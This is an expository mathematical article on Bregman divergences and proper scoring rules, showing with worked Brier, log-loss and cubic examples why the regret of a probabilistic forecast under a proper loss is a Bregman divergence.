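# Bregman divergences and the evaluation of probabilistic forecasts

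## Forecasts, losses and regret

A probabilistic forecast assigns a probability to each possible outcome, such as 0.4 to rain tomorrow and 0.6 to a dry day. Statisticians grade the forecast afterwards with a scoring rule, or loss, which is a formula that computes a penalty from the forecast and the outcome. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, reported several months of trials with one such rule at the U.S. Weather Bureau. Public forecasting tournaments now use scoring rules too. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, mention Good Judgment Open, which uses Brier's score, and Metaculus, which uses a logarithmic score.

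A Bregman divergence measures how far one point lies from another using a convex function, roughly one whose graph curves upwards like a bowl. It is the gap, at the first point, between the function and the plane that touches its graph at the second. Lev Bregman introduced the idea in 1967 to solve optimisation problems, without reference to forecasting. Suppose a forecaster states one set of probabilities while another is right. If forecasters can minimise their expected loss by stating the probabilities they believe, then, subject to some technical conditions, the average extra loss from the mistake is a Bregman divergence.

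### Forecasts as vectors

Suppose exactly one of m outcomes will happen. A forecast is then a vector q = (q₁, …, qₘ) of m nonnegative numbers that add up to 1. The set of all such vectors is the probability simplex. It is a line segment for two outcomes, a triangle with a forecast of certainty at each corner for three, and a tetrahedron for four. A weighted average of two forecasts is another forecast, so the line segment between any two points of the simplex stays inside it.

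A forecast of a yes-or-no event needs only one number. If q is the probability of rain, the full probability vector is (q, 1 − q).

Here p is the distribution that outcomes really follow. Readers who doubt that tomorrow's weather has a true probability can take p to be the distribution that the forecaster believes. The algebra is the same either way, but an error is a distance from reality on the first reading and the added penalty for misreporting one's own opinion on the second. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (Alamri, Caprio and Brown, 2026) calls the average penalty under the true distribution "objective risk" and the average penalty under the forecaster's own beliefs "subjective risk".

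### Loss, expected loss and regret

A loss ℓ(y, q) is the penalty for forecast q when the outcome is y. Two losses are enough for most purposes. For a yes-or-no event, with y equal to 1 if the event happens and 0 otherwise, the Brier loss is the squared error (q − y)². The log loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecast assigned to the actual outcome.

Before the outcome is in, one can only average. The expected loss is

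L(p, q) = p₁ ℓ(1, q) + … + pₘ ℓ(m, q),

which for rain comes down to p ℓ(1, q) + (1 − p) ℓ(0, q). Once the forecast is fixed, the penalties are fixed numbers and p merely weights them, so the expected loss is linear in p. It is usually far from linear in q.

Now take a day on which rain has probability 0.7 and the forecast says 0.4. Under the Brier loss the penalty is 0.36 if it rains and 0.16 if it stays dry, and the expected loss is 0.7 × 0.36 + 0.3 × 0.16 = 0.30. How much of that is the forecaster's fault? Expanding the squares gives

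L(p, q) = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

The first term does not depend on the forecast, and the second is zero only when q = p. The best possible forecast is therefore 0.7, and even that has an expected loss of 0.21 because the weather is uncertain. The bad forecast added the remaining 0.09.

These three quantities have standard names. The least achievable expected loss is the Bayes risk, H(p), which many authors also call generalised entropy. The excess over it is the regret:

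R(p, q) = L(p, q) − H(p).

Under the log loss, the expected loss of forecasting 0.4 for the same day is 0.7 × 0.916 + 0.3 × 0.511 = 0.795, the Bayes risk is 0.611 and the regret is 0.184. The best forecast is again 0.7, because the derivative of the expected loss with respect to q, −p/q + (1 − p)/(1 − q), is zero exactly when q = p.

The two losses have different units, so a regret twice as large under log loss does not mean that log loss treats this error as twice as serious. Multiplying a loss by a positive constant multiplies every regret by that constant without changing which forecast is best. Brier's own version, for example, adds the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", so it is twice the loss above and runs from 0 to 2. Adding a term that depends only on the outcome leaves the regret unchanged. If every forecaster's loss were one point higher on rainy days, the expected loss and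 the Bayes risk would both rise by 0.7, and the regret would stay at 0.09.

### Proper losses

In both calculations the forecaster did best by stating p. A loss with this property for every p is proper, and it is strictly proper if every other forecast does strictly worse. A loss that is the same for every forecast is proper but not strictly proper, as Border mentions in passing in the lecture notes *Convexity and incentive design*.

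The absolute error |y − q| is not proper, although it looks at least as natural as the squared error. When p = 0.7, its expected value is 0.7(1 − q) + 0.3q = 0.7 − 0.4q, which falls as q rises. The honest forecast of 0.7 therefore has an expected loss of 0.42, while a forecast of 1 has an expected loss of only 0.30.

| Forecast when p = 0.7 | Brier loss | Log loss | Absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
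| 0.4 | 0.30 | 0.795 | 0.54 |
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.611 | 0.42 |
| 1 | 0.30 | infinite | 0.30 |

The best answer is likewise 1 for every p above one half, and it is 0 for every p below one half. A forecaster graded on absolute error should therefore never state an intermediate probability unless the chances are exactly even, in which case every answer has the same expected loss. Other powers of the absolute error fail less severely. *Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments* (Reid and Williamson, 2009) lists every power except the second among the losses that are not proper. With the cube, a forecaster who believes 0.7 does best to report about 0.60; with the power 1.5, the best report is about 0.84.

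Brier wrote his paper about this problem. He complained that forecasters were "hedging" or "playing the system", since it is often easier to work out which forecasts a scoring scheme rewards than to work out the weather, and he wanted a scheme that "should influence the forecaster in no undesirable way". The danger remained even after good losses became available. Meteorologists often report a skill score, which for a loss is one minus the ratio of the forecaster's loss to that of a reference forecast, typically the long-run local frequency. In *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, Gneiting and Raftery (2005) warn that such scores are generally improper even when the loss inside them is proper. Suppose that, for a single forecast, the reference probability of rain is 0.3 and the forecaster believes it is 0.7. Dividing by the reference's loss makes an error on a dry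 day count far more than the same error on a wet one, and the report with the best expected skill is 0.3. Gneiting and Raftery add that, by a 1973 result of Allan Murphy's, the gain from such hedging becomes negligible as independent forecasts accumulate.

### Convex functions and tangent planes

A function φ is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph. In symbols, for every x and y and every λ between 0 and 1,

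φ(λx + (1 − λ)y) ≤ λφ(x) + (1 − λ)φ(y).

A function is concave if the inequality runs the other way, so that its negative is convex:

φ(λx + (1 − λ)y) ≥ λφ(x) + (1 − λ)φ(y).

The Bayes risk is concave because extra information cannot increase the lowest expected loss a forecaster can achieve. If a coin toss decides whether tomorrow's chance of rain is 0.4 or 0.7, a forecaster who does not see the coin should say 0.55, with an expected Brier loss of 0.2475. A forecaster who sees it can say 0.4 or 0.7, with an expected loss of 0.24 or 0.21, which is 0.225 on average. Seeing the coin cannot make the best expected loss worse, since the forecaster is free to ignore it. The Bayes risk of a mixture is therefore at least the mixture of the Bayes risks, which is the definition of concavity. Waghmare and Ziegel give the general proof, which is the same argument in symbols.

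The gradient of a smooth function at a point y lists its slopes there, one for each coordinate:

∇φ(y) = (∂φ/∂y₁, …, ∂φ/∂yₘ).

With the gradient one can write down the tangent plane, the flat surface that touches the graph at y and has the same slopes. Its height above a point x is

φ(y) + ⟨x − y, ∇φ(y)⟩,

where the angle brackets mean: multiply matching coordinates and add up the products. For φ(x) = x₁² + x₂² and y = (1, 2), the function has height 5 and gradient (2, 4). One step along the first coordinate, at x = (2, 2), the plane has risen to 5 + 2 = 7 and the function to 8. A smooth convex function never dips below any of its tangent planes, and a smooth concave function never rises above one. With a single variable the plane is just the tangent line.

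### One forecast and many

Regret is an expectation, so it can't be measured from a single day's loss. Suppose the chance of rain is 0.7 and the day turns out dry. A forecaster who said 0.4 has a Brier loss of 0.16, while one who said 0.7 has a loss of 0.49. Averaging over many days reduces the effect of luck, and Waghmare and Ziegel describe the usual practice as comparing average losses over a common set of cases. Two forecasters who face the same days have the same Bayes risk, so it cancels, and the difference between their expected losses equals the difference between their regrets, even though nobody knows the true probability p. If one forecasts for a desert and the other for a mountain coast, their Bayes risks can differ, and a lower average loss may only mean that the weather was easier to predict.

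Reid and Williamson distinguish the point-wise regret of a single estimate from the full regret, which is the average point-wise regret over the cases that arise. Both compare the forecast with the true probabilities, and neither can be negative.

Researchers in online learning, who study forecasts made one after another without assuming a true distribution, use "regret" for a different quantity. Their cumulative regret is the forecaster's total loss over a sequence minus the total loss of the best rival in a fixed group, chosen in hindsight. In ten cases from Brier's paper, it rained three times. The best constant forecast in hindsight was 0.3, with a total loss of 2.1, halved to match the Brier loss above. Forecasting 0.2 every time would have given a total loss of 2.2, and so a cumulative regret of 0.1 against the constant forecasts. The actual forecasts varied from case to case and had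 a total loss of about 0.95, so their cumulative regret was about −1.15. Cumulative regret can be negative because the benchmark is only the best of a limited group. The Bregman results concern R(p, q), whose benchmark is the true distribution.

### Signs and the order of arguments

Formulas from different papers cannot always be combined directly, because sign conventions differ. Gneiting and Raftery treat scores as rewards to maximise. *Learning Against Nature* (2026) also works with payoffs, and defines regret as the utility a decision-maker forgoes. With rewards, the signs are reversed, so the best achievable expected score is a convex function, equal to −H. According to Waghmare and Ziegel, most of the more recent literature treats scores as penalties.

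The order of arguments is the difference more likely to mislead. In both R(p, q) and the divergence notation D(p‖q), the true probability comes first and the forecast second. Alamri and colleagues use this order for their divergence, as does *Proper local scoring rules* (2011), but Gneiting and Raftery put the forecast first, as do Waghmare and Ziegel. Swapping the arguments doesn't change the regret under the Brier loss, which is (p − q)² in either order, but it does under the log loss. Forecasting 0.4 when the true probability is 0.7 gives a log loss regret of 0.184, while forecasting 0.7 when the true probability is 0.4 gives 0.192. This gap is small enough to be mistaken for a rounding error, but it can be very large for forecasts near 0 or 1.

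### Early history

The theory developed along two lines, one in forecasting and one in convex programming, that took more than thirty years to meet. Brier proposed his score in 1950. Border found Brier's argument hard to follow, and credits I. J. Good with proving in 1952 that the logarithmic score is strictly proper. Brier's score is strictly proper too, as the expansion of the squares above confirms. In 1956 John McCarthy stated which rules are proper in general, but gave no proof; Border credits the full proof to Hendrickson and Buehler in 1971. In a letter to the economist Martin Shubik, McCarthy (1981) recalled that his problem had been how to pay a weatherman so that he reveals his actual probabilities, and that Gleason had found an error in the case of just two possible weathers. Leonard Savage's 1971 paper on eliciting personal probabilities developed the representation of proper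 rules by convex functions that now bears his name and McCarthy's. In Leningrad, Bregman (1967), in *A relaxation method of finding a common point of convex sets*, was working on convex programming, the minimisation of convex functions under constraints. According to *The method of Bregman projections in deterministic and stochastic convex feasibility problems* (2021), his method looks for a point that several convex sets share by moving to the nearest point of one set after another, with "nearest" measured by what is now called the Bregman divergence. Thirty years later, Censor and Zenios (1997), in *Parallel Optimization*, still presented such "generalized distances" as tools for jobs like image reconstruction and planning radiation therapy. Gneiting and Raftery, and also Reid and Williamson, credit the detailed study of the link between the two lines to Grünwald and Dawid in 2004 and to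 Buja, Stuetzle and Shen in 2005.

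## The Bregman distortion of a differentiable function

Let φ be a differentiable function on some region of n-dimensional space, and let x and y be two points of that region. The Bregman distortion of x from y is

D(x‖y) = φ(x) − φ(y) − ⟨x − y, ∇φ(y)⟩.

The function φ is the distortion's generator. The terms after φ(x) subtract the height at x of the tangent plane at y, so the distortion is the height of the graph above that plane at x. It is negative where the graph lies below the plane. In the earlier example of a tangent plane to x₁² + x₂², the distortion is 8 − 7 = 1. This distance is vertical, as Nielsen, Boissonnat and Nock (2007) stress in *Bregman Voronoi Diagrams*, not perpendicular to the plane.

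The word "distortion" comes from *A scaled Bregman theorem with applications* (Nock, Menon and Ong, 2016), which uses it for any differentiable φ and keeps "divergence" for convex ones. The general case needed its own word because the paper's theorem rewrites certain distortions with non-convex generators as rescaled divergences. Other authors use the word more loosely. In *Clustering with Bregman Divergences* (Banerjee, Merugu and colleagues, 2005), a distortion function is any measure of the error made when one point stands in for another.

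However many dimensions there are, only the values of φ on the line through x and y matter. Harremoës (2017), in *Divergence and Sufficiency for Convex Optimization*, makes this explicit by setting f(t) = φ(y + t(x − y)), so that t = 0 is the point y and t = 1 is the point x. The distortion becomes

D(x‖y) = f(1) − f(0) − f′(0).

If f(t) is the position of a car after t hours, the Bregman distortion is how much further the car goes in the first hour than it would have gone at its starting speed. If the car never slows down, f is convex and the distortion can't be negative.

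The distortion is also what remains of φ(x) after subtracting the constant and linear terms of its Taylor expansion at y. Reid and Williamson describe it this way for functions of one variable, and note that Brunk and colleagues used the expression in one dimension in 1957, before Bregman. According to Harremoës, Bregman divergences became popular only after Banerjee and colleagues studied them systematically in 2005.

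### The sign of the distortion

Suppose the domain is open, meaning that it contains none of its boundary points, and convex, meaning that it contains the segment between any two of its points. Then the distortion is never negative if and only if φ is convex.

One half of the proof starts from a convex φ. For 0 < λ ≤ 1, the definition of convexity gives

φ(y + λ(x − y)) ≤ (1 − λ)φ(y) + λφ(x).

Subtracting φ(y) from both sides and dividing by λ turns this into

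(φ(y + λ(x − y)) − φ(y)) / λ ≤ φ(x) − φ(y).

As λ shrinks to zero, the left side approaches ⟨x − y, ∇φ(y)⟩, the slope of φ at y in the direction of x. The inequality still holds in the limit, and subtracting the slope from both sides gives D(x‖y) ≥ 0.

For the other half, suppose that no distortion is negative. Pick any x, y and λ between 0 and 1, let z = λx + (1 − λ)y, and average the distortions of x and y from z:

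λD(x‖z) + (1 − λ)D(y‖z) = λφ(x) + (1 − λ)φ(y) − φ(z).

The gradient terms cancel because λ(x − z) + (1 − λ)(y − z) = 0. The left side is nonnegative, so the right side is too, which is the inequality that defines convexity. The equation holds for every differentiable φ. Its right side is the height of a chord above the graph, which Reid and Williamson call the Jensen gap.

A convex φ can still have zero distortion between different points. The function that equals x² for positive x and 0 elsewhere is convex and differentiable, but it is constant for negative x, so D(−1‖−2) = 0. To rule this out, φ must be strictly convex, meaning that its graph lies strictly below each chord between the chord's endpoints.

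To see why, suppose φ is strictly convex and D(x‖y) = 0 for some x ≠ y. The tangent plane at y then meets the graph at both x and y, so it coincides with the chord along the segment between them. Strict convexity puts the graph below the chord at the midpoint, and hence below the tangent plane, which is impossible for a convex function. Conversely, if D(x‖y) is positive whenever x ≠ y, the left side of the averaged equation above is positive, so φ is strictly convex. *Re-examination of Bregman functions and new properties of their divergences* (2018) contains a finer version of the first implication, that D(x‖y) is positive if φ is convex overall and strictly convex on the open segment between x and y.

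A distortion that vanishes only at x = y is not enough to establish strict convexity, since the distortion of −x² also vanishes only there but is negative everywhere else. A strictly convex function can have a second derivative of zero at some points, as x⁴ does at the origin. Its distortion there is D(x‖0) = x⁴, which is positive for all x ≠ 0.

### Concave generators

Replacing φ by −φ reverses the sign of every term in the definition, so the distortion of −φ is minus the distortion of φ. A concave function therefore has a distortion that is never positive. When an author writes of "the divergence generated by a concave function" H, the generator is really −H, and the divergence is

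H(y) + ⟨x − y, ∇H(y)⟩ − H(x),

the height of the tangent plane above the graph.

The sign flip matters for forecasting because the Bayes risk is concave. Under the Brier loss it is H(p) = p(1 − p), with slope 1 − 2p. Its distortion for 0.7 and 0.4 is 0.21 − 0.24 − 0.3 × 0.2 = −0.09. Reversing the sign gives 0.09, the Brier regret of forecasting 0.4 when the right probability is 0.7. Alamri and colleagues build the flip into their notation by defining the generator as minus the expected loss of the honest forecast. Banerjee and colleagues instead start with a convex φ and remark that −φ corresponds to the generalised entropy of Grünwald and Dawid.

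### Gaps, edges and kinks

Both halves of the proof used points between x and y, so the domain must contain them. The criterion can fail on a domain with a gap, even when the function curves upwards everywhere on it. Take φ(x) = 1/x² on the line with zero removed. Its second derivative, 6/x⁴, is positive throughout this domain. The tangent line at y = 1 has slope −2 and reaches height 5 at x = −1, where the graph has height 1, so the distortion D(−1‖1) is −4. The same function gives a proper divergence on the positive numbers alone or the negative numbers alone, because neither set has a gap.

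A generator may have no finite slope at the boundary of the probability simplex. Banerjee and colleagues therefore allow x anywhere in a convex set but require y to lie in its relative interior. On the simplex, this means that the forecast y must give every outcome positive probability, although the true distribution x may give some outcomes probability zero. With negative entropy (defined below) as generator, D(1‖0.4) is 0.916, while D(0.4‖1) is infinite if one extends the formula to that case.

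Points in the simplex have m coordinates, but the simplex has only m − 1 dimensions because the probabilities must add up to 1. The definition still works. The coordinates of x − y add up to zero, so adding the same constant to every coordinate of the gradient doesn't change ⟨x − y, ∇φ(y)⟩, which depends only on the slopes of φ along the simplex.

A convex function has no gradient at a kink, but a subgradient can replace it. A subgradient is the slope of any plane that touches the graph at that point without rising above it. *Bregman divergences and error control via convex duality* (2026) defines its generalised distance using a subgradient r and keeps r in the notation because the distance depends on it. For φ(x) = |x| at y = 0, any slope r from −1 to 1 is a subgradient, and the divergence of x = 1 is 1 − r, which ranges from 0 to 2. Harremoës instead uses the slope in the direction of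 x, which is 1 here and gives a divergence of zero.

### Identities that need no convexity

Several of the most useful facts about Bregman divergences are plain algebra, and hold for the distortion of any differentiable function.

**Linearity.** For any numbers a and b, the distortion of aφ + bψ is a times the distortion of φ plus b times the distortion of ψ. This holds because the definition uses only values and gradients, which add and scale in the same way. Banerjee et al. and Nielsen et al. state the rule only for non-negative multipliers to keep the generator convex, but the identity is true without that restriction. Linearity also lets one build a generator coordinate by coordinate. If φ(x) = f₁(x₁) + … + fₙ(xₙ), the distortion of φ is the sum of the n one-dimensional distortions.

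**Affine invariance.** Adding an affine function ⟨a, x⟩ + b to φ does not change the distortion. The distortion is linear in φ, and an affine function has zero distortion because it is its own tangent plane at every point. Therefore x² and x² − x, which is the negative of the Bayes risk of the Brier loss, generate the same divergence.

Conversely, if two generators have the same distortion, their difference ψ has zero distortion, so ψ(x) = ψ(y) + ⟨x − y, ∇ψ(y)⟩ for every x. With y fixed, the right side is affine in x, so the distortion determines its generator up to an affine term. One can also recover a generator directly from the distortion by fixing a point a and setting φₐ(x) = D(x‖a). This function differs from φ only by the tangent plane at a, so Banerjee and colleagues can use it as a generator of the same divergence. Conveniently, its value and gradient at a are both zero.

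**The three-point identity.** For any x, y and z,

D(x‖z) = D(x‖y) + D(y‖z) + ⟨x − y, ∇φ(y) − ∇φ(z)⟩.

To prove the identity, we expand D(x‖y) + D(y‖z). The two copies of φ(y) cancel, leaving φ(x) − φ(z) − ⟨x − y, ∇φ(y)⟩ − ⟨y − z, ∇φ(z)⟩. Adding the last term of the identity replaces ∇φ(y) with ∇φ(z) in the first product. The two products then combine into ⟨x − z, ∇φ(z)⟩, which gives D(x‖z).

*Online Learning* (2019), a textbook, credits the identity to Chen and Teboulle in 1993, and Nock and colleagues call it the triangle equality. With squared distance as the generator's distortion it is the law of cosines from school geometry:

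‖x − z‖² = ‖x − y‖² + ‖y − z‖² + 2⟨x − y, y − z⟩.

When x − y and y − z are at right angles, the last term is zero and the identity reduces to Pythagoras' theorem. A convex generator gives a corresponding Pythagorean inequality, in which y is the point of a convex set nearest to z.

Setting z equal to x gives a formula for the two directions added together:

D(x‖y) + D(y‖x) = ⟨x − y, ∇φ(x) − ∇φ(y)⟩.

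The function values have disappeared, and only the change in slope between the two points is left.

### Three generators worked through

For φ(x) = x², the slope at y is 2y, and

D(x‖y) = x² − y² − 2y(x − y) = (x − y)².

With x = 0.7 and y = 0.4, the distortion is 0.49 − 0.16 − 0.24 = 0.09. In several dimensions, the sum of squared coordinates likewise generates the squared straight-line distance.

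The second generator, for x between 0 and 1, is

φ(x) = x ln x + (1 − x) ln(1 − x),

which is known as negative entropy. Its slope at y is ln(y/(1 − y)), the log-odds of y. The tangent line at y simplifies a good deal, since its height at x is

y ln y + (1 − y) ln(1 − y) + (x − y)(ln y − ln(1 − y)) = x ln y + (1 − x) ln(1 − y).

Subtracting this from φ(x) gives

D(x‖y) = x ln(x/y) + (1 − x) ln((1 − x)/(1 − y)).

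This is the relative entropy, also called the Kullback–Leibler divergence after the two statisticians who introduced it in 1951. For 0.7 against 0.4, the graph has height −0.611 at 0.7 and the tangent line has height −0.795, so the divergence is 0.184. For 0.4 against 0.7, the heights are −0.673 and −0.865, so the divergence is 0.192. The two divergences sum to 0.376. The formula for the two directions together gives the same value, since the log-odds of 0.7 and 0.4 are 0.847 and −0.405, and 0.3 times their difference is 0.376.

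For several outcomes, Banerjee and colleagues take logarithms to base 2. Because the divergence is linear in its generator, this only multiplies every value by a constant, so 0.184 becomes 0.265 bits. With m outcomes, the generator is the sum of the terms xⱼ ln xⱼ. Its divergence on vectors of positive numbers is the sum of xⱼ ln(xⱼ/yⱼ) minus the sum of the differences xⱼ − yⱼ. If both vectors are probability distributions, the second sum is zero and only the first, the familiar formula, remains.

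The cube behaves differently. For φ(x) = x³, the slope at y is 3y², and

D(x‖y) = x³ − y³ − 3y²(x − y) = (x − y)²(x + 2y).

For the cube, f(x) = x³, the distortion is D(x‖y) = (x − y)²(x + 2y), which has the same sign as x + 2y when x ≠ y. For example, D(2‖1) = 4 and D(−3‖1) = −16, while D(−2‖1) = 0 even though the two points are distinct. On the non-negative numbers, x + 2y is never negative, and the cube is strictly convex and generates an ordinary Bregman divergence.

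| Generator | Where it is convex | D(x‖y) | D(0.7‖0.4) | D(0.4‖0.7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x² | the whole line | (x − y)² | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| x ln x + (1 − x) ln(1 − x) | from 0 to 1 | x ln(x/y) + (1 − x) ln((1 − x)/(1 − y)) | 0.184 | 0.192 |
| x³ | from 0 upwards | (x − y)²(x + 2y) | 0.135 | 0.162 |

### What fails without convexity

On the whole line, the cube's distortion is useless as a measure of error. D(x‖1) falls without limit as x goes to minus infinity, so no point minimizes it, and every x below −2 has a smaller distortion than the point 1 itself, whose distortion is zero. The three-point identity still holds, but one can't read its terms as distances. If a regret had this form, some dishonest forecast would have a lower regret than the honest one.

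Adding enough of a convex function can make the distortion nonnegative, but it also changes the measure of error. Between −1 and 1, the generator x³ + 3x² has distortion (x − y)²(x + 2y + 3), which is never negative because x + 2y is at least −3.

Weakening the requirement on φ to quasiconvexity doesn't work either. A function is quasiconvex if, for every level c, the points where it is at most c form a convex set. In one variable, this allows any function that falls and then rises, and any function that only rises, such as the cube or the logarithm. Nielsen and Hadjeres (2019), in *A note on the quasiconvex Jensen divergences and the quasiconvex Bregman divergences*, point out that the Jensen gap of such a function can be negative. For the cube and the points −3 and 1, the average height is −13 and the height at the midpoint is −1, so the gap is −12. They restore non-negativity by measuring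 from the higher endpoint instead of the average of the two, and then take the same kind of limit that turns Jensen gaps into Bregman divergences. For the cube, this gives 12 from −3 to 1 and infinity from 1 to −3. For distinct points, one direction is always infinite. This makes the result a poor substitute in most uses, though Nielsen and Hadjeres find families of probability distributions for which it is suitable.

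### Why a divergence is not a distance

A metric, the mathematical notion of distance, is zero only between identical points, is the same in both directions, and obeys the triangle inequality, which means that going from one point to another through a third is never shorter than going directly. A Bregman divergence with a strictly convex generator is also zero only between identical points, but it usually differs between the two directions and never obeys the triangle inequality.

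Asymmetry arises because the tangent plane touches the graph at y, and exchanging the points moves it to x, where the slope is different. Between 0.7 and 0.4 the effect on relative entropy is slight, but D(0.5‖0.001) is 2.76 and D(0.001‖0.5) is only 0.69. Relative entropy therefore penalizes unwarranted near-certainty, such as a forecast of 0.001 when the true probability is 0.5, far more than a forecast of 0.5 when the outcome is nearly certain.

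Which generators are symmetric? Suppose φ has one variable and two derivatives. Equating D(x‖y) with D(y‖x) gives

2(φ(x) − φ(y)) = (x − y)(φ′(x) + φ′(y)).

Differentiating with respect to x and collecting terms gives φ′(x) − φ′(y) = (x − y)φ″(x). Exchanging x and y gives φ′(x) − φ′(y) = (x − y)φ″(y). So φ″(x) = φ″(y) for every pair of points, and φ is quadratic. For the probability of a yes-or-no event, the only symmetric divergences from such generators are therefore multiples of the squared difference. Nielsen and colleagues prove the corresponding result in several dimensions, where the matrix of second derivatives must be constant. Such a matrix can give some directions more weight than others, as in the Mahalanobis distance.

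The triangle inequality fails even for squared distance. On the line, D(2‖0) = 4, while D(2‖1) + D(1‖0) = 2. Reid and Williamson say only that Bregman divergences do not always satisfy it, but the three-point identity gives a stronger statement. Choose y strictly between x and z. Then x − y is a positive multiple of y − z, say c(y − z), and the last term of the identity is

c⟨y − z, ∇φ(y) − ∇φ(z)⟩ = c(D(y‖z) + D(z‖y)).

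For a strictly convex generator, the direct divergence from one point to another always exceeds the sum of the divergences over two steps between them. For example, the relative entropy from 0.7 to 0.4 is 0.184, but the sum over two equal steps is about 0.093. Taking the square root turns squared distance back into a metric, but not relative entropy, because its square root still differs between the two directions.

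### Convexity in each argument

For fixed y, D(x‖y) is φ(x) minus an affine function of x, so it is convex in x whenever φ is convex, and strictly convex whenever φ is strictly convex. This argument does not work for y, because y appears inside the gradient.

The cube on the non-negative numbers shows what can happen. For x = 2,

D(2‖y) = 8 − 6y² + 2y³,

which is 8 at y = 0, 6.75 at y = 0.5 and 4 at y = 1. The middle value is above 6, the average of the other two, so the function is not convex in y. *Learning Against Nature* overlooks this possibility: the paper infers from a strictly convex generator that the divergence is strictly convex in the decision-maker's action, which is its second argument. Its two leading examples, squared error and relative entropy, do have that property, but the cube is strictly convex between 0 and 1 and does not.

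In one dimension, the divergence D(x‖y) of a convex generator φ need not be convex in y, but it never decreases as y moves further from x. This is because its derivative with respect to y is (y − x)φ″(y), and φ″(y) ≥ 0.

Joint convexity, where D is convex as a function of the pair (x, y), is a stronger property than convexity in each argument. *Divergences. Scale invariant Divergences. Applications to linear inverse problems. N.M.F. Blind deconvolution* (2020) shows that, for a strictly convex generator φ of one variable with enough derivatives, the divergence is jointly convex exactly when 1/φ″ is concave. For x², 1/φ″ is the constant ½, and for negative entropy it is x(1 − x). Both are concave, so both divergences are jointly convex. For x³ it is 1/(6x), which is convex rather than concave on the positive numbers, so the divergence is not jointly convex. Virosztek (2014), in *On a problem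 of Bauschke and Borwein*, shows that a divergence that is jointly convex on vectors can lose this property when its generator is extended to symmetric matrices.

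## Why the regret of a forecast is a Bregman divergence

If a forecast gives rain a probability of 0.4, its expected Brier loss depends on the true probability p. The expected loss is 0.16 at p = 0, when rain is impossible, and 0.36 at p = 1, when rain is certain. Expected loss is linear in p, so its graph is the straight line between those two points. Every forecast has such a line, and the heights of its endpoints are the forecast's two possible losses.

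### From straight lines to a divergence

Draw the lines for all forecasts in one picture. The Bayes risk H(p) is the height of the lowest line at p, so its graph is the lower edge of the whole bundle, or its lower envelope. This gives a second proof that H is concave. Let r = λp + (1 − λ)p′ be a mixture of two probabilities. For every forecast q,

L(r, q) = λL(p, q) + (1 − λ)L(p′, q) ≥ λH(p) + (1 − λ)H(p′).

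The right side does not involve q, so the inequality still holds when we choose the q that minimizes the left side, making it equal to H(r). This does not require the loss to be proper. *Proper losses regret at least 1/2-order* (Bao and Takatsu, 2024) uses the same fact for any number of outcomes.

Properness fixes where each line meets the envelope. If the true probability is q, then q is a best forecast, so L(q, q) = H(q) and the line for q touches H at q. It can't pass below H anywhere else. The gap L(p, q) − H(p), as a function of p, is therefore smallest at p = q, where it is zero. If H is differentiable there, the gap has slope zero at that point, which means that the line and the curve have the same slope. The line for q is the tangent to H at q:

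L(p, q) = H(q) + ⟨p − q, ∇H(q)⟩.

Subtracting H(p) from both sides gives the regret,

R(p, q) = H(q) + ⟨p − q, ∇H(q)⟩ − H(p).

The regret is the height of the tangent above the curve, which is the Bregman divergence D(p‖q) with generator −H. With m outcomes, the lines become planes over the simplex, and the same argument holds.

When the forecast is 0.4 and the probability of rain is 0.7, the tangent at 0.4 under the Brier loss has height 0.30 at 0.7, while the curve has height 0.21 there. The gap of 0.09 is the regret.

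Reid and Williamson (2018), in *Composite Binary Losses*, draw all the lines side by side as a surface, with the penalties for the two outcomes along opposite edges. The picture makes it plain how little freedom a proper loss leaves. For an honest forecast to be best, the derivative of the expected loss with respect to q must vanish at q = p, so

q ℓ′(1, q) + (1 − q) ℓ′(0, q) = 0,

where the prime means the derivative with respect to q. Anyone who has chosen the penalties for rainy days has thereby chosen those for dry days, up to a constant.

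The absolute error is not a proper loss, and its regret is not a Bregman divergence. Its line for forecast q runs from height q at p = 0 to height 1 − q at p = 1. All these lines cross where p and the expected loss both equal one half, and their envelope is the smaller of p and 1 − p. At p = 0.7, the line for the honest forecast q = 0.7 lies 0.12 above the envelope, so the honest forecast has a regret of 0.12. A Bregman divergence would give it zero regret, since D(p‖p) is always zero.

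### Building a loss from a function

The derivation also runs backwards. Take any differentiable function H on the simplex, concave or not. Let e_y be the vector with 1 at outcome y and 0 elsewhere, which is the corner of the simplex where y is certain. Define the penalty for forecast q on outcome y as the height above that corner of the tangent plane at q:

ℓ(y, q) = H(q) + ⟨∇H(q), e_y − q⟩.

For a yes-or-no event, the loss is H(q) + (1 − q)H′(q) if the event happens and H(q) − qH′(q) if it does not. When H(q) = q(1 − q), these simplify to (1 − q)² and q², the Brier loss.

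To find the expected loss, average the penalties with weights p. The corners e_y then average to p, so L(p, q) = H(q) + ⟨∇H(q), p − q⟩, and honesty costs L(p, p) = H(p). Reporting q instead of p adds

L(p, q) − L(p, p) = H(q) + ⟨p − q, ∇H(q)⟩ − H(p),

which is minus the Bregman distortion of H. The loss is proper exactly when this excess is never negative, and hence exactly when H is concave. It is strictly proper exactly when H is strictly concave.

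H need not be symmetric between the two outcomes. The function H(q) = q − q³ is concave between 0 and 1 and peaks near 0.58. The formulas then give a penalty of (1 − q)²(1 + 2q) on rainy days and 2q³ on dry ones. If rain has probability 0.7, a forecast of 0.4 has an expected loss of 0.492, against 0.357 for an honest forecast of 0.7. The excess of 0.135 equals the divergence between those two points that q³ gave earlier, because −H and q³ differ only by the affine term q. According to Gneiting and Raftery, Robert Winkler argued for asymmetric losses like these because symmetric ones do not always reward forecasting skill appropriately.

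### A function that fails

The function H(q) = q²(1 − q)² looks like a reasonable measure of uncertainty. It is zero when the outcome is certain and largest at even odds. But it is not concave, because its graph flattens out towards both ends and curves upwards below about 0.21 and above about 0.79. The recipe gives the penalties

ℓ(1, q) = q(1 − q)²(2 − 3q) and ℓ(0, q) = q²(1 − q)(3q − 1).

Suppose the forecaster believes that rain has probability 0.1. An honest report gives a loss of 0.1377 if it rains and −0.0063 if it does not, so the expected loss is 0.0081. A report of 0 gives a loss of 0 in either case. The report of 0 has the lower expected loss because the tangent at 0 is flat at height zero, while the graph rises above it.

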